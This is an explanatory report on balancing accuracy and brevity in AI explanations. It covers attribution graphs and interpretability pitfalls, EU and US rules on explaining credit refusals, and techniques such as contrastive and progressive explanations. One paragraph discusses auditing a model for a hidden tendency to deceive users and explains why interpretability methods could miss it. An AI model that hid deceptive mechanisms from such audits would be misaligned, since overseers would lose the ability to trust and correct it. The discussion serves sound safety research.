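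The three-step summary gives no answer if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues wrote such passages, for example by mentioning Mary's enjoyable day before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time on these passages, compared with less than 1% normally. The summary helped the researchers find this weakness, but it doesn't explain why the right name still had the higher probability in the other 77% of cases.

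### From a network to a diagram

Researchers at Anthropic later developed a method for tracing how a model produces a particular word. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features and the influences between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

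Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the model's MLPs that is built from features. The training penalizes errors in imitating the MLPs and the use of many features at once, much as LIME's formula penalizes error and complexity. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word on average, and its reconstruction error was about 22%.

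The features are easier to read than neurons, but the substitute model built from them differs from the original. For a smaller research model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

To correct the substitute model for each prompt, the researchers add the difference between it and the original as "error nodes" and copy the original's attention. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, though not necessarily by the same process. Nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what caused them. When the model refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could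 not trace the refusal back to its source.

**Tracing influence.** The strength of a link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight:

influence of s on t = a_s × w_(s→t)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input only because the attention is fixed. The graph therefore shows what information attention moved between words but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the words after "(B)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want to know.

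Graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and the features for a familiar name can suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone with a familiar name, part of the explanation is that the unable-to-answer features were inactive, so the graph omits them.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and links with the least influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. For one prompt, they report how much different amounts of pruning cost:

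| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features in the graph, rather than from error nodes or nodes the researchers pruned. Increasing the graph from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while adding another 181 nodes raises it by only 0.17.

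A graph with 55 nodes is still hard to read, so the researchers grouped similar features by hand and named each group. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers combined them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for a prompt about an acronym. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

Grouping by hand probably loses information, and Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain. They also deliberately leave out some necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics.

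The final diagram for the Dallas prompt is short. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step is real. They also found direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the explanation that the model identifies the state and then names its capital is sound but incomplete.

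Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the effects of removing a feature on other features. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph had put the effects in the right order. In a broader comparison, changes to the substitute and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

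These figures come from the team that developed the method and cover two fairly small models. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A simplified model may match the original only on the kind of data used to compare them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([]){}". The models had to predict which closing bracket came next, so they had to track which brackets were still open.

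An attention head compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier words to draw on. Friedman and colleagues shortened these lists by keeping only the directions in which they varied most, a common way to make a network's activity easier to plot and interpret. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

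Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the head give all its attention to one earlier bracket instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar data can therefore differ from it on another.

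Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to complete Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a whole circuit in a commercial model.

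One likely cause is that simplification keeps the strongest patterns of activity, which are not always the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of its activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

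The same problem affects image classifiers. Some methods summarize a classifier's activity as a few concepts, such as "fur" or "ears". Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, started with images that a classifier had labelled correctly, rebuilt its internal activity from such concepts, and passed the result through the rest of the network. With one existing method, accuracy on pictures of trains fell from 100% to 40%. Their own method therefore minimizes two kinds of error:

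½‖A − A′‖² + λ × KL(p‖q)

A is the original activity and A′ is the activity rebuilt from the concepts. KL measures how much the predictions made from the rebuilt activity, q, differ from the original predictions, p. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the predictions the same.

This method kept the original accuracy in that test. To explain why the classifier recognized a rabbit, an older method had ranked the head as the most important concept, while the new one ranked the body's fur first. Bhusal and colleagues note that the head may seem more intuitive to people, so the older explanation may be more plausible but less faithful. However, Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that agreement on one set of images is not enough to show that the concepts will work for unfamiliar images.

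### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually label a feature after reading passages of text in which it is active. A common way to score a label is to give it, without the feature's activity, to a language model, which predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word in a set of texts. The researchers then compare the predictions with the actual activity. Ameisen and colleagues also used language models to score how interpretable their features were, and the scores rose as they trained larger sets of features. But they still labelled features by hand because they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

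A label's score depends heavily on which texts are used to test it. Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 words in a collection of texts, and its label fits the 20 strongest responses but only half of the others. The label fits all of the examples that a researcher is most likely to read, but only 51% of the full set. Weak responses are often harder to label because they can involve several unrelated concepts. Partly for this reason, Ameisen and colleagues show weaker examples alongside the strongest ones, but a short label can still easily describe only the strongest.

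A label can also be too broad. Claude 3.5 Haiku has many features that seem to mean "say 'during'". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A test of such a label therefore has to include cases where the feature should be active according to the label but is not.

The researchers could check their labels unusually well in arithmetic, because they could run the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had mistakenly labeled it "sums ending in 5" when they had only examples of text to go on. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 37 + 58. The researchers expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list every case.

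An explanation may be inaccurate even when its labels are accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

Language models can now describe whole circuits in plain English. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The description is clear and mostly accurate, but it credits the research to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the score of the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads act indirectly, by changing what the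 name movers attend to. The opening summary omits the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score.

GPT-5's description refers to published work on the circuit, so it is not good evidence that a language model could analyse an unfamiliar network. To test that, a researcher would need a circuit that nobody had written about and experiments to check the model's description of it.

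### Fuller accounts or useful partial ones

To address these losses, Ameisen and colleagues want to build fuller accounts by explaining attention, organizing features into broader and narrower concepts, and training substitute models to match the original model's mechanisms directly. Their long-term goal is a set of readable parts and connections that are valid for every prompt, not just one.

Adding more features does not by itself make a description both brief and accurate. Larger sets of features reproduced the model's activity more accurately, but the individual features became more specific, so people had more pieces to group. Larger sets were also slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change's effects several layers later, and considerably worse at predicting the size of those effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently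 requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". To make such graphs manageable, they use an interactive display that lets a researcher follow one path and look up details when needed. When the method worked, the display usually let them get an overall picture of a graph within one or two hours.

The other response is to accept a partial account that is accurate enough for a particular purpose, as Suzuki and Wang recommend for explanations in general. If someone wants to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin, the short diagram and the experiment with California are enough, because the direct links from Dallas to Austin don't change the answer. Wang and colleagues' incomplete circuit was good enough to suggest sentences that would confuse GPT-2 small, although they admit that someone could have found such sentences without it.

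Partial accounts are much weaker evidence that a network does not do something than that it does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users. A graph that shows such a mechanism, backed by an experiment, would be good evidence that it exists. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the mechanism could still be in the error nodes, the unexplained attention or the parts the researchers pruned. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would be very likely to miss important computations of this kind, so a failure to find a problem should only slightly increase confidence that a model is safe.

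## What does the law require a short explanation to contain?

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person affected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12(1) requires the company to provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Companies therefore have to balance detail against brevity, and neither article sets a length or a method for the explanation.

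These rules cover decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state her case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. She can hardly do any of this without knowing the reasons for the decision.

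### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on how the two demands fit together is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, that made credit agencies answerable for such scores. The CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

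Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation did not let her understand how the score was produced. Another court, in Vienna, later found signs that the explanation was also false. The explanation suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month.

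The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR gave her a right to all of this.

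The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, the court held, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it.

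The word "actually" makes this a requirement of soundness, since a company can't satisfy it with a sensible reason that its system didn't use. The ruling also requires all *relevant* information about the procedure, but not completeness. An explanation of CK's refusal doesn't have to predict how the system would treat every other customer, so the judgment doesn't require what Rao considers impossible.

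The CJEU reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text uses "meaningful", while the Dutch uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant". The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so information that is easy to read but useless would not be meaningful.

### What the judgment leaves open

The CJEU suggested one way to explain a credit score, known as a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result.

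A counterfactual may not be enough by itself, because the same judgment requires that CK understand which of her data the company used. If she learned only that she would have passed with €200 more income a month, she would not know whether the company had also used her address or her sex. A cautious company would therefore probably give her both a counterfactual and a list of the data it used.

The judgment also gives CK little help in checking whether an explanation is true. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. If the company told her a different result from the one behind the refusal, it has to explain the difference. But the CJEU did not give her a right to the expert's list of scores. A person in her position has to rely mostly on data protection authorities, which can obtain any information they need from the company.

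Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this objection must disclose the protected information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

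This procedure can separate the two demands by letting the authority examine the formula while CK receives a short explanation. However, the judgment requires this disclosure only when a company claims the information is protected, so it does not ensure that someone checks every explanation.

### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to describe how its system works. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* quotes the main rule, that the lender's statement must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score.

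Regulation B does not set the number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, which is why American notices rarely contain more. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, limits a disclosure of the key factors behind a credit score to four, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them.

Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If an applicant lost points because of the age of her car, the lender has to tell her so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

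The commentary also accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who passed or only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. More precisely, the first comparison uses people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The two methods can produce different answers, as in this invented case:

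| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| Debts | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 on debts, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 2 points short on income and 15 on debts, so debts are the main reason. Both notices would be accurate under the commentary. The first is more useful if she wants to pass next time, but she still could not tell from it how many points she needed to gain.

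These methods suit systems that add up points for separate factors. In more complex models, the effect of one factor can depend on others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which says that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. According to a lawyers' commentary, JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, a lender therefore breaks the law by using technology that leaves it unable to give the reasons. The commentary criticizes the circular for offering lenders no help in meeting this duty, even though the CFPB had acknowledged the difficulty in 2020.

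The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as recorded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy organization. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the lawyers had already observed that the circular added nothing to what those two require. Lenders with complex models therefore still have to give specific reasons, but they can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current view.

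### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation, set out on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

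Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the lender's system refuses Ana automatically, she would use the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is more likely to matter if a loan officer considers the system's recommendation alongside other evidence before deciding. AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it excludes cases already covered by other EU law and applies only to high-risk systems.

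BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's reasoning in the CK case should also guide how Article 86 is interpreted. BEUC, a European federation of consumer organizations, wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. Such explanations would help people complain, but they would be hard to fit into a short letter, and BEUC does not explain how to keep them concise.

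It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the timetable as amended in July 2026. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so by the letter of the law the right already applies. But the amendments postponed three sections on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

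A lender could argue that its system is not legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can use Article 86 against it before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not resolve the question. It also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 for much longer.

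### Why NIST lists two separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to decide what lenders must write, but its researchers have described the conflict more directly than these laws do. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as IR 8312, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that:

- a system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation)
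- the intended listener should be able to understand them (meaningful)
- they should correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works (explanation accuracy)
- the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

"Meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" are separate because an explanation can satisfy either one without the other. Accuracy depends on how well the explanation reflects how the system works. Whether it is meaningful depends on the listener, so the same text can be meaningful to an engineer but not to an applicant.

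In CK's case, "equal weighting" was easy to understand but apparently did not describe the assessment that led to her refusal. The expert's formula would have been accurate, but few customers could have followed it. With a single overall score for quality, a company could make up for an inaccurate explanation by writing it more clearly. Separate principles for accuracy and clarity require the company to check both.

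The accuracy of an explanation is also different from the accuracy of the decision. A lender can accurately explain a refusal that resulted from a mistake, such as an incorrect figure for the applicant's debts.

### Two letters to Ana

Under EU law, the lender could write to Ana: "We used three facts about you: your income, your debts and whether you have a guarantor. We lend only to people who have a high income and either low debts or a guarantor. You have a low income, high debts and no guarantor."

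This letter identifies the data, describes the procedure and lets Ana work out what would have changed the result. The CJEU referred to the *extent* of a change, so the lender should probably also state what income counts as high and what debts count as low.

An American notice could be even shorter: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested. Excessive obligations in relation to income. No guarantor." The first two phrases appear on Regulation B's sample form, and the lender would have to add the third. Ana would learn three true reasons, but not that she needs a high income and either low debts or a guarantor.

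| What Ana would learn | EU letter | American notice |
|---|---|---|
| The facts that counted against her | Yes | Yes, if they are principal reasons |
| How the facts combine | Yes | No |
| What would have led to approval | Yes | No |

An American lender may not have to list all three. SHAP assigns five-ninths of the blame to Ana's income and two-ninths each to her debts and missing guarantor. A lender could argue that only income is a principal reason and send her the true but misleading letter about her income alone. Listing all three would be safer, because the lender must not omit a principal reason and three is below the suggested limit of four.

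Ben's American notice could lead him to make a different mistake. It would list his debts and the missing guarantor, so he might spend a year paying off debts while also looking for a guarantor, when either would have been enough. An EU letter that described the rule would show him that he needed to do only one.

The EU letter is harder to write when a model uses four thousand facts. The lender has to tell Ana which of her data it used, but a complete list would not be concise. The lender could group the facts under headings such as payment history and existing debts, then add a counterfactual it has checked by rerunning the model. The CJEU did not decide how broad those headings may be or how many counterfactuals an applicant should receive. An American lender has a clearer stopping point of about four reasons.

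## Which ways of explaining are both accurate and understandable?

The law mostly leaves the method of explanation to the company, so a lender that wants to write honest and readable letters has to choose among the methods researchers have proposed. Some methods shorten an explanation by carefully selecting what to include. Others change the order of the detail, add a correction, or replace the model itself. A lender could combine several of them.

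### Answering the listener's question

In a 2019 review, the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things. He found that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely want every cause of an event, so a good answer gives only the causes that account for the difference.

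Such an answer can be short without containing anything false. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of a program that fetches coffee. It can use the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, or a colleague called Ann's machine, if she is in her office, or a shop, which costs money. Programs of this type store explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. If the program fetches its own staff card, the full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six parts:

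- its goal was kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it ranked its own card above a colleague's
- it ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

An answer to "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?" needs only two of these: the program had its own card, and it ranked that card above a colleague's. The other four would have been the same if the program had borrowed a card.

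Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated programs and found that answers to such questions were significantly shorter. In an experiment with people, he found some evidence that they preferred these answers, trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

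Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her but approved her sister. The lender can answer, "Your sister has a high income and a guarantor, and you have neither." It can leave out debts because both sisters have high debts. The answer is true and shows Ana one way to get the loan. But she may conclude that debts never matter, when either paying off her debts or finding a guarantor would get her the loan.

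A short answer of this kind therefore depends on the lender knowing which comparison the applicant has in mind. When a question does not state an alternative, Winikoff's program considers every possible one and keeps any cause that matters for at least one of them. This is safer but makes the answer longer again.

The method also needs accurate causes to select from, and a neural network doesn't store its reasons explicitly as the coffee program does. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that works out what kind of explanation a question calls for and then runs an existing tool to produce it. In one example, the tool produced rules with an average length of only 1.4, but their fidelity (how well they match the model) was 0.4. The system can therefore choose the right kind of explanation and still describe the model poorly.

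### Doctors and patients

Listeners' questions depend partly on their role. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on the system's output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought a prediction that a patient would change beds needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors might confuse with another lung disease.

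*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals.

People's satisfaction with an explanation can depend more on its format than on its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler scoring method among medical students and members of the public. People said they understood and trusted the simpler method more than SHAP's charts when they read it as text, but not when they saw it as charts.

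Adapting the reasons themselves to what listeners expect is riskier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they recognize fake online reviews. The answers included a lack of personal detail and an implausible emotional tone. The researchers then instructed a language model to explain a fake-review detector's decisions in these terms, and 166 people compared these written explanations with ones that highlighted words. They rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction and trust, among other measures. These ratings don't measure whether the detector used the cues in the explanation. If it had reacted to something else, such as punctuation, an explanation about emotional tone would be plausible but unfaithful.

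Doctors also rate some explanations highly but can still make mistakes when using them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box drawn on the image combined with a written report. Across all the methods in the survey, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses.

The listener's expertise affects how much harm a wrong explanation does. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations of skin diagnoses on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), lay people became more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that the effect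 weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. Orson Xu, who led the study, concluded in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

A longer explanation can work better for experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* reports that radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone and a list of possible diagnoses both helped less, and radiologists who saw the list followed the AI's mistakes more often. Because the comparison is with no AI, part of the 12.2 points must come from the diagnosis itself.

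The steps described features of the image, clinical clues and reasons for ruling out other diseases. A radiologist can check all of these against the scan, even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way. A lay person usually can't, so she can judge the text only by its fluency. Ana can check the lender's figures for her income and debts, but not its rule.

### Giving detail in steps

In progressive disclosure, the lender gives a short account first and the listener can open the rest if she wishes, so the lender doesn't have to guess how much detail each listener wants. Meske and colleagues recommend this for people under time pressure. One person they interviewed said that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and an expert complained of systems with "30 plots slapped down" in front of the user.

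*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment on this method with 32 participants. They read about the data behind a tool that recommends real estate, in one of four versions:

| | All at once | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | Short overview | The same overview, in parts |
| **Detailed** | Full information | Full information, opened gradually |

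Participants rated their mental load and wrote a critique of the tool. Presenting the detailed version in steps led to the best critiques, at a mental load comparable to that of the summaries. Presenting it all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than a summary. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, but this did not help them evaluate the tool.

With 32 people in four groups, each version had only about eight readers. A comparison between two groups of eight will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is a large effect, so "comparable" mental load doesn't rule out a large difference. The project's public account gives no scores or test statistics, which makes it hard to judge how much the critiques improved. The explanations covered the tool's training data, not a particular decision.

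*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) provides some indirect support. It used eye-tracking to compare how news readers looked at one-line and detailed notices saying that AI had helped to produce an article. The one-line notices drew more visual attention, perhaps because readers wondered what the AI had done. Participants said they would ideally like to open the details on demand.

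People who ask for this option may not use it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans with an AI system's help. They could find out why it rated one applicant as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Infobae reports that they often chose not to find out, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. Chan suggests that people avoid information that could complicate a decision or make them morally uncomfortable.

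Progressive disclosure may suit applicants like Ana better than loan officers, because she has a strong reason to open her explanation, while Chan's participants had a reason to leave theirs closed. Because making explanations available is not enough, Chan recommends training and incentives that encourage professionals to examine them.

Progressive disclosure also makes it easy for a lender to hide an awkward fact behind a link while keeping it technically available. The short account has to avoid misleading someone who reads nothing else. "Your income is too low" fails this test, however good the linked pages are.

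### Adding a second explanation

A lender can also correct a likely misreading directly. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that each supplies what the other omits. They build on their earlier finding that people read unstated information into accurate explanations. They argue that disclaimers, another possible remedy, cannot list everything an explanation omits.

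In one example, an AI system predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature-importance chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may assume that lowering her cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the chart corrects that impression.

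In this method, the designer first identifies what information an explanation contains and what people are likely to read into it. The designer then looks for a second explanation that adds something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without much repetition. The two must also have enough in common for a person to connect them. For example, a counterfactual for one patient works poorly with a chart of what matters across all patients, because the patient may not see how they relate.

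Xuan and colleagues express the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. The shared amount should be small but not zero. The paper suggests what could go into H, such as the number of features or new concepts, but gives no formula for it. A designer can use the equation to compare options roughly, but not yet to measure them.

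The method works well in Ben's case. If the lender tells him only that he would have got the loan with a guarantor, he may think his debts don't matter. SHAP scores his debts and his missing guarantor at 7/24 each against him, and his high income at 5/24 in his favour. With these scores next to the counterfactual, he can see that his debts counted as much as his missing guarantor. But the lender could tell him more in one sentence, "debts below our limit would also have been enough", and he wouldn't have to learn how to read a chart.

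Nobody has yet shown that paired explanations reduce misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues plan user studies to compare them with simple disclaimers, and acknowledge that a complicated pair could harm trust or increase mental load. The delivery riders responded less well to a combined explanation than its parts would suggest, which is a reason to test paired explanations before relying on them.

### Lengthening a description until it passes a test

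In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) set a limit on the error and then look for the shortest description that meets it. Writers usually choose the length of an explanation first and then hope that it is accurate enough.

They worked with models that are already mathematical formulas. One language model describes a formula in words, starting with a single sentence about the overall trend. Another reads only the description and tries to write down the formula. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs:

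δ(g, f) = max |g(x) − f(x)|

Here f is the original formula, g is the one recovered from the text, and δ is the largest difference between their results. If δ is more than 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome, the first language model writes a more detailed description. There are five levels of detail, and the method fails if δ is still above this limit at the last one.

It succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, mostly with fairly simple descriptions:

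| Most detailed content of the description | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Overall trend | 4.8% |
| Each term and the direction of its effect | 63.3% |
| Relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| Curves and interactions | 11.0% |
| Full mathematical account of every term | 5.2% |

The formulas Mayrhuber and colleagues used were small, with between 3 and 17 nodes (the numbers, variables and operations in a formula). Every description of the smallest, x₁ × x₂, passed, but the success rate was only 62% for the dataset whose formulas had 12 to 17 nodes. All of these formulas are far smaller than a credit model with four thousand inputs.

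The length of a successful description also depended a good deal on luck. For four of the five datasets, the level of detail varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. The correlation between a formula's size and the detail it needed was only 0.28.

A description that passes may still be hard for a person to understand. The reader was a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and the same model wrote the descriptions, so writer and reader may have shared habits of wording that a person would find obscure. If the reader's first attempt at the formula was wrong, it received a correction with the size of the error, which a person receiving a letter would not get. Many of the short descriptions that passed presumably contained the formula's coefficients, because a phrase like "risk rises with weight" isn't enough to calculate a number to within 2%. Mayrhuber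 and colleagues list a test with people as future work.

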